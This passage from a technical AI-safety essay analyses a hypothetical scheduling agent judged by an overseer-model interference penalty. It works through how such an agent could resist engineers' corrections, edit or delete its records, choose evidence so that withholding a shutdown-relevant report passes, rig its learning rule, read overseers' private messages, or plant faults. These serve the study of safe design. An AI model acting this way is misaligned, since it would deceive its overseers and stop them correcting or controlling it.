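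### The same choice for the overseer model

Suppose the scheduling agent's q is 0.12 because of an unintentional error, and an engineer is about to correct it to 0.40. Under the agent's current model, plan A scores 10 and plan B scores 5. A TI-considering agent foresees that it will choose plan B after the correction, so it would sacrifice up to 5 points to prevent the correction.

Suppose that q is accurate at 0.40 and a software fault is about to lower it to 0.12. The TI-considering agent foresees that it would then withhold the report. By its present model, this would lower its score from 5 to −18, so it would give up as many as 23 points to prevent the fault.

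| Type of agent | Before a correction of q from 0.12 to 0.40 | Before a corruption of q from 0.40 to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Future-model evaluation | Gives up to 5 points to prevent it | Gives up to 5 points to ensure it |
| Current-model evaluation, TI-considering | Gives up to 5 points to prevent it | Gives up to 23 points to prevent it |
| Current-model evaluation, TI-ignoring | Gives up nothing | Gives up nothing |

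A lexical constraint can make the TI-considering agent resist changes to q much more strongly. The constraint forbids plan A under the agent's current model, which sets q at 0.40. If the constraint also covers the agent's later conduct, no task gain can compensate for a change that would lead it to choose plan A, so it would sacrifice the whole night's schedule to keep q at 0.40. This resistance is useful when a fault would lower q, but the agent would resist just as strongly if an engineer were lowering q because the overseers had become more tolerant.

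### What the formal results cover

Everitt and colleagues state four relevant results, two about reward functions and two about predictive models. Each holds under conditions on what the reward function or the model can affect.

| Result | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| For the reward function | Its only possible instrumental goal is to preserve the function (Claim 2) | It has no instrumental goal to influence the function (Claim 3) |
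| For the predictive model | It may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model (Claim 8) | It has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9) |

Claims 8 and 9 concern a version of Hibbard's proposal in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. If the predictive model changes, the same reward function can encourage different behaviour even though nothing outside the agent has changed. For example, one model might represent 90 percent confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. A TI-considering agent could prevent this by preserving the model or by adjusting the reward function to match the new one.

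A weighted interference penalty has much the same structure. It computes a score from the forecasts of the overseer model, which is part of the predictive model. Claim 9 depends on there being no path of arrows from the agent's action through a later model to the score. Computing the penalty with M_k removes the arrow from M_t to the penalty, so the argument should apply here too.

This is still an extension of the work by Everitt and colleagues, who consider rewards based on beliefs about the actual state of the world, whereas q is a belief about what would have happened if the agent had not interfered. Their diagrams also assume an agent that maximises an expected sum, but a lexical constraint is not a term in such a sum. The arithmetic of the scheduling example suggests that current-model evaluation also removes the motive to edit in this setting, but one example does not prove that it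 does so in general.

Claim 8 is weaker than Claim 2 because it does not rule out other reasons to influence the model. The scheduling agent has such a reason, since it uses its overseer model both to calculate the penalty and to predict which schedules people will approve. A TI-considering agent might therefore want a better model for planning while keeping the old one for the penalty.

### The assumptions and how they fail

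All four claims assume that the reward function or model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption can fail for a reward function. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might change its own reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

An overseer model can similarly fail to be private. Suppose a separate program reads q each evening and gives extra computing time, worth 3 points, to any agent whose q is below 0.20. Under current-model evaluation, "edit, then B" scores 5 + 3 − c = 8 − c. A TI-ignoring agent therefore makes the edit whenever c is less than 3, intending to send the report. But once q is 0.12, it plans again, finds that plan A scores higher, and withholds the report. A TI-considering agent would foresee this and not edit q.

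Keeping q private also conflicts with oversight. Engineers have good reason to inspect q and to treat the agent differently depending on what they find. But if they do, q affects the world through their decisions as well as the agent's, and the designers must check whether any of those effects would reward the agent for a lower prediction.

Claim 2 also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. Without this assumption, a TI-considering agent might alter the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An overseer model cannot satisfy such a condition, since its purpose is to carry information about what people will do. For Claim 9, Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the agent to plan as if its later versions would not treat their updated models as evidence about the world.

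The score must also not depend on later versions of the scoring rule. Claims 2 and 3 include this as an assumption, and Claims 8 and 9 require the reward function to stay fixed. A bonus for every night the log shows a low interference figure would break this condition, because the later model would produce that figure and the agent would again gain by editing the model. The agent must also score later steps with its present weight w. Otherwise, even if it cannot gain by lowering q, it could still gain by setting w to zero.

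### Errors that are already in the model

Judging plans by the current model does not make that model accurate. If q is 0.12 because of an unmotivated error, the agent still scores plan A at 10 and withholds the report, without tampering with anything. Nor does this method correct any distortion that a motivated prediction has already introduced into M_k.

A corrupted model causes the same problem, because the agent then uses it as its current model. Suppose a fault lowers q from 0.40 to 0.12 on Monday. Before the fault, a TI-considering agent would have given up 23 points to prevent it. On Tuesday, the agent judges plans by the corrupted value, so it would give up 5 points to prevent the repair. A TI-ignoring agent would have done nothing to prevent the fault, but it has no reason to obstruct the repair.

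Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. For an interference penalty, letting the user make changes seems more important. Engineers can keep backups and monitor for faults without the agent's help, but they may be unable to repair a model that a capable agent is defending.

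The accidents could still be serious. Suppose a routine clean-up would delete some of the overseer model's data and free up storage worth 0.1 points. A TI-ignoring agent scores "clean up, then B" at 5.1 and runs the clean-up, even if it can foresee that the damage will lower q to 0.12. It then plans again with the damaged model and withholds the report. The agent never aimed to lower q, and a backup helps only if somebody notices the damage before the agent withholds the report.

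### What the agent will learn

Fixing the estimate at the moment of planning also removes a reason to learn about the overseers. Suppose a strict team and a lenient team take turns overseeing the agent. If the agent sent the report, the strict team would shut it down with probability 0.70 and the lenient team with probability 0.10. The agent thinks each team is equally likely to be on duty tonight, so q is 0.40. If it withheld the report, either team would shut it down with probability 0.10. The agent can give up 1 point to find out which team is on duty.

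If it is the lenient team, withholding the report does not change the chance of shutdown, so plan A carries no penalty and scores 12. If it is the strict team, D(A) is 0.60 and the agent does better by sending the report, which scores 5. An agent that accounts for how it will use the answer values asking at (12 + 5)/2 − 1 = 7.5, compared with 5 for sending the report without asking. An agent that holds q at 0.40 for all later steps expects to send the report whatever the answer is, so it values asking at 5 − 1 = 4 and doesn't ask.

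*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) restates Good's theorem that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. That theorem concerns uncertainty about facts. The paper proves a counterpart for uncertainty about the agent's own values, and says no such result existed before. The baseline estimate involves both kinds of uncertainty, because it describes a fact about the overseers but the penalty also makes it part of the standard by which the agent judges plans. An agent that fixes q to protect the standard gives up the benefit of learning the fact. The paper also notes that the guarantees about factual evidence can fail in strategic settings, which could include one where the overseers behave differently because the agent has asked about them.

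The agent can still learn without planning to. Hibbard points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent improves its predictive model from its history because it is built to, not because it has judged a better model to be worth having. The scheduling agent can therefore update q every night while still judging plans by its current model. However, a TI-considering agent may see those updates as a threat to its present standard and switch them off. In the later book, Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition. The self-modification paper likewise warns that a realistic agent designed to learn its values may modify itself to stop learning.

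Overseers also change over time, so an agent that stopped updating its model of them would eventually be measuring its interference against how they used to be. Hibbard makes this point about human values in general, asking whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today.

Hibbard lets the standard evolve but filters out actions that corrupt it. The agent judges the results of each past action by the values people had just before it, then by the values they had afterwards. If the later values are more favourable, the action may have made people easier to please, and the agent assigns it a value of zero. The strictest version rejects an action if the later values are more favourable at any time, while the milder versions look at the average or the trend.

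A similar filter for the overseer model would compare the penalty before and after an action and reject any action that made the same conduct look less like interference. This would catch the edit from 0.40 to 0.12. But it would also reject asking which team is on duty whenever the honest answer was the lenient team, because that answer lowers q to 0.10. The filter needs a way to distinguish a drop caused by evidence from one caused by tampering.

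### Scoring by the current learning process

Everitt and colleagues suggest a generalisation that draws this distinction. The agent scores its plans with the predicted output of its current learning process, instead of with its current estimate. Let L_k be the procedure that the agent now uses to turn evidence into an overseer model, and let E_t be the evidence it will have by step t. The total becomes

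sum over t of [ G_t − w · D_t(L_k(E_t)) ]

The agent now assigns a value of 7.5 to asking about the team, because L_k would use the answer to revise q. It still gains nothing by overwriting the stored estimate, because L_k returns 0.40 from the same evidence whatever the stored figure is. "Edit, then A" therefore scores −18 − c, as before.

Dewey's value learner is similar, since its estimates can change while its learning rule stays the same. Hibbard observes that the agent's probability-weighted sum of candidate utility functions is a single utility function that does not change. The agent can therefore have a consistent standard without preserving its current estimate.

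If L_k uses only the log as evidence, the agent can delete the entries for nights when a similar report led to a shutdown, and L_k will return 0.12 from what remains. "Delete, then A" then scores 10 − c, so the agent again has a motive to tamper with its beliefs. Hibbard's model-based agents learn from their past actions as well as their observations. If E_t includes the deletion, a good learning process can avoid treating the missing entries as evidence of tolerant overseers.

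The learning process could also be wrong, and a TI-considering agent might defend it against correction, as it would a mistaken estimate. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose an agent that is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. It plans for what it expects to learn but has no reason to stop engineers from replacing the process. If learning causes problems, the engineers can substitute a process that always returns the current estimate, which turns the agent back into an ordinary TI-ignoring one.

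Even with a sound process that nobody tampers with, the agent can still influence q by choosing which evidence the process receives.

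## Choosing evidence and steering what the agent learns about its overseers

An agent that doesn't tamper with its predictor or its records still chooses which files to open, whom to ask and when to stop looking. The scheduling agent, for instance, can check a duty roster to see which team is overseeing it tonight. Its q is 0.40 before it checks, and becomes 0.70 if the strict team is on duty or 0.10 if the lenient one is. The two teams are equally likely to be on duty, so its average q after checking is still 0.40.

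The average stays the same for any evidence the agent might collect. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, probability theory requires that

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the estimates the agent could end up with, weighted by the probability of each. Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and pointed out that no plan can raise your expected confidence in a fixed proposition. If an agent expects an investigation to lower q on average, it should already have lowered q.

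So if the penalty is proportional to q, a Bayesian agent gains nothing by choosing which evidence to look at. Plan A's usual penalty is 30 if the agent doesn't look at the roster. If it looks, the penalty is 60 half the time and zero otherwise, which also averages 30.

This holds only for the agent's own estimate. If a separate program calculates the penalty from different starting beliefs, the agent can expect true information to move the program's estimate in a particular direction. *Information Validates the Prior* proves that, under certain conditions, one party expects better evidence to bring another party's estimate closer, on average, to what the first already believes. Suppose the program gives the strict team a 50 percent chance of being on duty and the agent gives it 20 percent. The agent expects that forwarding the roster would bring the program's estimate to 0.22 on average,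 which cuts the expected penalty on plan A from 30 to 12. If the agent gave the strict team an 80 percent chance, it would expect the estimate to rise to 0.58 and would withhold the roster.

### A ban with a tolerance

The lexical constraint depends only on whether q exceeds a threshold. With a tolerance of 0.05 and p(A) at 0.10, it permits plan A whenever q is at most 0.15. Estimates of 0.16 and 0.70 rule the plan out equally, so the agent loses nothing more when an unfavorable estimate is far above the threshold, and it can use this to get favorable estimates more often.

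With no evidence, q is 0.40 and the agent can never choose plan A. With the roster, it can choose plan A on half of all nights, when the lenient team is on duty. It can do better still with evidence that is slightly worse than the roster. Let m be the share of nights on which the constraint permits plan A. On those nights q is at most 0.15. On the others it is at most 0.70, the value it takes when the agent is certain that the strict team is on duty. The average has to be 0.40, so

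0.40 ≤ 0.15m + 0.70(1 − m), which gives m ≤ 0.30/0.55 = 6/11

To reach this limit, the agent needs a source that never identifies the lenient team as strict but fails to detect the strict team one time in eleven. Suppose the strict team posts in a staff channel on ten of every eleven evenings it is on duty, and the lenient team never posts. If the agent sees a post, q is 0.70. If it sees none, the chance that the strict team is on duty is (1/2 × 1/11) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/11) = 1/12, so q is 0.10 + 0.60/12 = 0.15, which is just within the limit.

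| Evidence the agent consults | Resulting q | Average q | Share of nights when plan A is within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Duty roster | 0.10 or 0.70, equally often | 0.40 | 1/2 |
| Staff channel | 0.15 (6/11 of nights) or 0.70 (5/11) | 0.40 | 6/11 |

The method comes from economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who can choose what to investigate but must report the full outcome to a judge. Both start with a 30 percent belief that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so the judge convicts 60 percent of the time, even though she knows why the prosecutor chose it.

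The scheduling agent both chooses the investigation and is bound by its result. It always updates correctly on what it finds, so an engineer who audited each night's reasoning would find no mistake.

In this example, the agent gains little over the roster because the tolerance is tight. With a tolerance of 0.20, the limit on q would be 0.30. The agent could still use plan A on half of all nights with the roster, but with well-chosen evidence it could do so on three-quarters of them, including half of the nights when the strict team was on duty. With a tolerance of zero, the agent could not improve on the roster at all.

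Selection of this kind may be detectable. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, the judge acquits only when she is certain the defendant is innocent, and convicts on evidence that is only just strong enough. For the scheduling agent, this would mean estimates of either 0.70 or exactly 0.15. Engineers who found a long run of estimates just inside the tolerance would have good reason to check how the agent was gathering its evidence.

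Even without a source that has a convenient error rate, the agent could read log entries one at a time, stopping as soon as q falls to 0.15 and otherwise reading until it is sure which team is on duty. If each entry moves q only slightly, the agent stops at 0.15 with probability 6/11, as before, because q must still average 0.40. *A Theory of Influence*, by the economists Brocas and Carrillo, analyses this form of influence, in which everyone sees all the evidence but one person decides how much to collect. A committee chairman has this power if he can keep a discussion going or call the vote. According to USC, the university where they work, the pair also found that the influence shrinks, and sometimes vanishes, when people have other accessible sources of information. For an overseer model, a designer could get a similar effect by having somebody else choose the evidence, or by fixing in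 advance how much the agent must read.

### When the agent would rather not know

The weighted penalty is not quite proportional to q either, because D cannot fall below zero. This didn't affect plan A, since q never drops below p(A). It does affect a plan E, in which the agent sends a shortened report and either team would shut it down with probability 0.30. If the agent doesn't look at the roster, the penalty is 100 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 10. If it looks and finds the strict team, the penalty is 40. If it finds the lenient team, q is 0.10, which is below p(E), so the penalty is zero rather than negative. Looking therefore raises the expected penalty from 10 to 20, which gives an agent committed to plan E an incentive not to look.

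Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general rule for such cases. No information is best if the payoff is a concave function of beliefs, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and full information is best if the payoff is convex. The penalty on plan E is flat until q reaches 0.30 and then rises, so the agent's score is flat and then falls, which makes it concave.

An agent that can change its plan after looking at the roster also has a reason to look. Suppose it can choose between plan E, which has a task gain of 16, and plan B, which scores 5. Without looking, the agent picks plan E and scores 6. If it looks, it keeps plan E on lenient nights and scores 16, and switches to plan B on strict nights and scores 5, for an average of 10.5. But if plan E has a task gain of 30, the agent scores 20 without looking and averages only 17.5 if it looks, so it avoids the roster even though it could act on what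 it learned. Looking and not looking score the same at a task gain of 25. The agent therefore has the most reason to avoid looking when it has the most to gain from the plan that interferes.

Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts a rational agent doesn't apply here. In the version that Skyrms presents, the value of an act depends only on the act and the state of the world, but this agent's score also depends on its own belief, q. Current-model evaluation removes the motive to select evidence, but only because the agent ignores whatever it learns later.

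### Learning rules that an agent can steer

An agent that updates correctly can spread its estimates out or bunch them together, but it cannot change their average. Many plausible learning rules lack this limit. For example, a developer might set q to whatever probability an overseer states when the agent asks. If the agent already knows that one supervisor would say 0.70 and another 0.10, a Bayesian would learn nothing by asking either of them. Under the developer's rule, the agent can ask the second supervisor, get q = 0.10 and withhold the report. It would give up as many as 7 points to ask the second supervisor instead of the first.

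*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described the general conflict. An agent meant to learn its values from people already has values, and those give it a reason to manipulate what it will learn. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave precise definitions. It treats a learning process as a rule that takes the complete history of an agent's actions and observations and returns probabilities for different reward functions. The same definitions work for a rule that returns q.

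- A process is riggable if its expected result depends on the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions.
- A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, all policies lead to the same expected result.
- A process is uninfluenceable if some fact about the environment determines the right answer, and the process does no more than update on evidence about that fact.

In symbols, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

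P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the history and μ is a possible environment. The agent's actions affect which history it sees, and so how much it finds out about μ, but they don't affect which reward function goes with each μ. It follows that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 from both rewards if the child asks the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more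 than the 1 available from asking the father. But judged by either reward function alone, asking the father would have been better. They prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy give up reward under all of them.

Rigging is easy to overlook in a rule that sounds like ordinary learning. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns rewards for admitting authorised users to the private part of a forum, and checks authorisation by asking for a password. The bot therefore has a reason to tell users the password. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that explains the 2020 paper, gives a subtler example. An AI wants to know what people prefer and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Its rule is to work out which guard is truthful and accept that guard's answer only once it is sure. If it is nearly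 sure and expects an answer it won't like, it can stop investigating, or use the time before it is certain to take control of the guard. Asking a guard at random and accepting the first answer is an unriggable rule, though it may well teach the AI the wrong thing.

### Why a fixed average is not enough

Unriggability prevents the agent from shifting the expected answer, but it still allows a good deal of manipulation. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* lists five things an AI could do without changing the expected answer when it thinks two answers from its human teachers are equally likely. It could decline to ask, ask casually, ask emphatically, build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or build one that predicts their answers and rewires them to say the opposite.

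Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to explain why an agent might want the reversal. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for white and black, so that it is rewarded if its side loses, which is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because each reward function has the same one-half chance of becoming the agent's goal as before.

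The scheduling agent could do something similar if its learning rule assumes the roster is correct and the agent can interfere only by swapping the two teams' names. Suppose the strict team's reviews take longer, so withholding the report gains 20 on strict nights and 12 on lenient ones. With an honest roster, the agent withholds the report only on lenient nights and averages 8.5. After a swap, the rule sets q to 0.10 when the strict team is really on duty. The agent then withholds the report from the strict team, sends it to the lenient team, and averages (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5. The average q is 0.40 either way, but the agent now withholds reports only on nights when doing so lowers the true chance of shutdown by 0.60.

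In these cases, there is no fact for the agent to learn. If the child thinks that the parents' answers are independent and equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor", asking either parent gives the same expected result. The process is therefore unriggable. It is still influenceable, because if the parents disagree, the "right" career is whichever one the child hears first. If the child knows that the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact, and it doesn't matter which parent the child asks.

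Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. With a large enough set of possible environments, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected results. However, the facts in the counterpart may be peculiar. For the child with independent parents, one counterpart has the child pursue 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward whenever both parents would say "banker". A designer therefore has to choose a sensible fact as well as make the process uninfluenceable.

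### Making the baseline a fact about the world

In their reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The first is direct learning, in which the agent's reward depends on a hidden fact that never changes, such as what the user really wants. The agent treats everything the user says as evidence about that fact. Claim 4 of the paper is that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for this evidence is to make it more informative about the hidden fact. This requires that the evidence affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward doesn't depend on the evidence. On the board with rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible, and it learns nothing from a source it knows to be unreliable.

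For the scheduling agent, the hidden fact could be which team is on duty. Each plan's penalty would depend on the true team's chance of shutting the agent down, and the agent would average over the two teams while it was unsure. Before the agent looked at the roster, plan E would have an expected penalty of 20, the average of 40 and zero, and looking would no longer raise it. With a task gain of 30, plan E would score 10 without looking, while the agent would score 17.5 on average if it looked, so it would look.

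A lexical constraint is harder to convert because the agent must know whether plan A is allowed before it knows the team. But a designer could require 99 percent confidence that the true interference is within the tolerance, instead of applying the tolerance to an average. Evidence chosen to permit plan A as often as possible would then permit it on about 50.5 percent of nights, compared with 50 percent for the roster.

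Claim 4's third condition is that the hidden fact carries no information about what happens next. Facts about overseers fail this condition for the same reason that an overseer model fails the similar one in Claim 2. The agent may therefore want information about the overseers for other purposes, such as finding out when they are least attentive.

The second construction fixes a safe policy and asks what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an envelope. If an agent must maximise whatever reward somebody writes in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it must maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, a note in its own handwriting tells it nothing. For a shutdown estimate, the safe policy might be to send a full report and wait, which gives

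q = sum over μ of P(μ | history) · P(shutdown | safe policy, μ)

In Claim 5, Everitt and colleagues consider the equivalent construction for a reward function. They conclude that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the one the agent would have had under the safe policy. This result requires the same assumptions as their earlier one about agents that preserve their reward functions.

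Armstrong and colleagues tested the second construction on a small grid version of the career example. The agent can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces its reward by 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother is two. The safe policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct career is whatever she would say. They trained a standard agent, which splits its reward evenly between the careers until it hears a first answer and then adopts that answer, and a counterfactual agent, which uses the safe policy.

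| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before the banker reward counts in full. In the second row, it can predict that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids both. A scheduling agent whose q stayed at a favorable default until an overseer spoke would have the same reason to avoid overseers.

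### What these constructions cost

Direct learning needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each piece of evidence under each possible version of the hidden fact. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this from data, because it never observes the hidden fact, so the designer has to supply it. Errors in the likelihood can have serious consequences. Suppose the overseers on duty approve a draft schedule without comment, which the lenient team does 80 percent of the time and the strict team 20 percent. The chance that the strict team is on duty falls to 0.20, and q falls to 0.22. If the designer had assumed that the strict team approves drafts only 2 percent of the time, q would have been about 0.11, and plan A would pass a tolerance applied to the average.

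A common choice is to assume that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want. Everitt and colleagues note that this assumption does not cover evidence the agent has corrupted, which need not look rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that, under a wide range of models of behaviour, data on what people do fit several reward functions that could describe their goals. These can rank policies very differently after even an arbitrarily small change to the environment. A record of routine nights could similarly fit several accounts of why overseers intervene, which would give different predictions for an unusual night.

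The counterfactual construction doesn't need a hand-written likelihood if overseers respond to reports in a stable way that the agent can learn from experience. But it may lead the agent to disregard real corrections. Suppose the overseers become stricter because they catch the agent withholding a report. They would not have become stricter if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start, so the change doesn't count towards q.

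Both constructions also leave the agent with a motive to extract information. Finding out which team is on duty raises the scheduling agent's expected score from 5 to 8.5, so it would give up as much as 3.5 points to find out. It would read the overseers' private messages if that took 1 point off its score, and the penalty would not discourage this. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. *Learning desiderata* accordingly treats unbiased learning and safe learning as separate goals. Its example is an AI that answers questions about what people would have valued had it never existed. This counterfactual makes the AI's learning unbiased, but the learning is safe only because the AI is also confined.

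A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* raises a different objection, that an agent whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile may still drug the teacher, even though its learning process is uninfluenceable because it has nothing left to learn. Similarly, an agent with an uninfluenceable q can still change p(A). The scheduling agent could withhold the report and plant an unrelated fault that raised its chance of being shut down to 0.38. If forecasts were accurate throughout, D(A) would be 0.02, and the overseers would still not know what the report contained.

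Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make q uninfluenceable, designers must therefore decide in advance what counts as a full report, an overseer and a shutdown decision, and they give up some of their ability to correct those definitions after the agent has started work.

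## Forecasts bent by training and by the search for plans

The distortions described so far begin with something the agent does, such as editing a file or asking the more lenient supervisor. An overseer model can also make convenient predictions when the agent has done nothing to it. The model's training may have favoured them, or a planner may have compared so many plans that it found one the model gets wrong.

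### Training the forecaster for reward

If developers train a model only for accuracy, it does best by giving the true probabilities. But a small error in a critical situation can cost an agent more than a large error in a situation it never meets, so accuracy on its own may not produce good decisions. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, therefore trained a model of the world and a policy towards the same objective, which favours events that look realistic and also bring a high return, meaning a high total reward. They showed that the best model by this standard is not the true one:

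q*(x) = p(x)R(x) / sum over x′ of p(x′)R(x′)

In this formula, x is a trajectory, or one complete course of events, p(x) is its true probability, and R(x) is its return, which must be positive. q* is a whole set of probabilities, not the baseline estimate q. The formula multiplies each trajectory's probability by its return, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This makes good outcomes look likelier than they are. It doesn't change certainties, but overseers' decisions are seldom certain.

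Suppose developers train the scheduling agent's overseer model this way, and a night on which the agent keeps running is worth five times as much as one on which it is shut down. If the agent sends the report, the forecast chance of shutdown becomes

0.40 / (0.40 + 5 × 0.60) = 0.118

If it withholds the report, 0.10 becomes 0.022 by the same calculation. Measured interference falls from 0.30 to 0.096, so plan A scores 2.4, still below plan B. At a ratio of eight, interference is 0.063 and plan A scores 5.7, which is higher than plan B.

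| Value of running, relative to shutdown | q | p(A) | D(A) | Score of A (B scores 5) | Score of A if only q is bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −18 | −18 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.036 | 0.146 | −2.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 2.4 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 0.077 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 5.7 | 12 |

When training distorts two forecasts in the same way, it distorts their difference less. The ratio has to exceed seven before plan A wins, whereas about 3.3 would be enough if training distorted only the baseline estimate. Correcting only one forecast can therefore do harm. At a ratio of five, an engineer who corrected p(A) but not q would cut measured interference from 0.096 to 0.018 and let plan A through.

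The size of the distortion also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 10 to the value of both outcomes would change their ratio from 5:1 to 15:11 and bring measured interference back up to about 0.25, even though it would not change which plan an ordinary reward-maximiser prefers.

### What the augmented reward corrects

Eysenbach and colleagues trained their policy inside this optimistic model with an augmented reward rather than the ordinary reward alone. The augmented reward is the logarithm of the ordinary reward plus log(p/q), where p and q are the true and modelled probabilities of what happens next. The added term is negative whenever an event is more likely in the model than in reality.

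For the scheduling agent, sending the report has a true expected value of 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 5 = 3.4. The bent model estimates it at about 4.5. Under the augmented reward, shutdown counts as log 1 + log(0.40/0.118) and running counts as log 5 + log(0.60/0.882). Both come to log 3.4, the logarithm of the true expected value. The correction is exact here because there is only one step. For longer sequences, the paper proves that the corrected total never exceeds the logarithm of the true expected return.

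This corrects the agent's estimate of its return, but the overseer model still gives 0.118, so an interference penalty calculated directly from the forecast would use the distorted figure. The correction is also hard to compute, since nobody knows the true probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues estimated the ratio with a classifier that learns to distinguish real events from modelled ones, and their guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal. In their larger robot-control experiments, they left the correction out of the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration. One model trained in those experiments predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before anything had touched the puck.

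### Optimism on purpose

Some developers want this bias. An agent that fits its model to its own experience learns what follows from the actions it already takes, and may never find out that a different action would have been better. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a term to the training of a world model, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. The term makes the model assign a higher probability to an imagined event if that event leads to a better result than expected. It has the same form as the term that usually trains the policy, with the model's prediction in place of the agent's action.

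They tested the method on 26 Atari games, with roughly two hours of play for each. An optimistic version of DreamerV3, an agent that practises inside its own world model, averaged 152.68 percent of human performance, compared with 97.45 percent for the original. Going by the scores for each game, Krull and Up N Down account for nearly all of that gain, and in Krull the average over the middle half of the runs fell. But the optimistic version nearly doubled the average score in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and exploration matters most. The average for a second agent, STORM, improved from 75.90 to 80.68 percent.

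The optimism has to be mild. Mete and colleagues gave the added term a weight of 0.0001, and a weight of 0.1 ruined learning. Suppose that, in a simple version of the overseer model, training maximises the average logarithm of the probability given to what really happens, plus a weight times the forecast chance of staying on. With a weight of 0.1, the forecast chance of shutdown falls only from 0.40 to 0.38. With a weight of 1, it falls to 0.23, p(A) falls to 0.05, and measured interference falls to 0.17.

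Optimism helps exploration because it tends to correct itself. The agent tries the promising action, gets a disappointing result, and the new data make its model less optimistic. But an agent that is too optimistic about its overseers withholds the report, so it doesn't get the data that would correct its model. The theory behind the method also requires the weight to shrink towards zero over time so that the model ends up accurate, but the main experiments kept the weight constant.

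### When the penalty itself trains the forecaster

So far the reward has depended only on whether the agent keeps running, so both forecasts shift in the same direction. If developers train the overseer model on the full score, including the penalty, that protection disappears. With a weight of 100, every 0.01 taken off q or added to p(A) raises plan A's score by one point. Training would push the two figures towards each other, and moving each by 0.12 would be enough for plan A to win. The training procedure would produce this motivated prediction without any decision by the agent.

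*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner whose designers ran into the same hazard. The planner scores each manoeuvre by its predicted return minus 50 times its predicted collision risk, which is the same form as a weighted interference penalty. Because drivers brake hard when something is wrong, a risk predictor trained on driving records might treat braking as a sign of danger. The designers therefore added a training term that penalises the predictor whenever it rates a braked version of a drive as riskier than the original. The easiest way to satisfy this term would have been to change the underlying world model so that the original drive looked more dangerous. To prevent this, they stopped the term's gradient, the signal that tells training how to adjust the system, from reaching the world model.

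Stopping the gradient is harder in a language-model agent, where the same network forecasts and acts. *WMLLM* (2026) has an agent predict the result of each candidate solution before trying it, and includes the prediction error in its training signal. *Role-Agent* (2026) also combines accuracy with task reward, but gives credit for accuracy only on actions whose task reward is not zero. This stops an agent from earning credit for predicting its own failures. If an agent learned to predict its overseers under that rule, and a shutdown left the task with no reward, the agent would earn credit for correctly forecasting that it would stay on but not for correctly forecasting a shutdown. This could lead to motivated reasoning in a language model, even though the rule rewards accuracy.

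### Searching an honest forecaster

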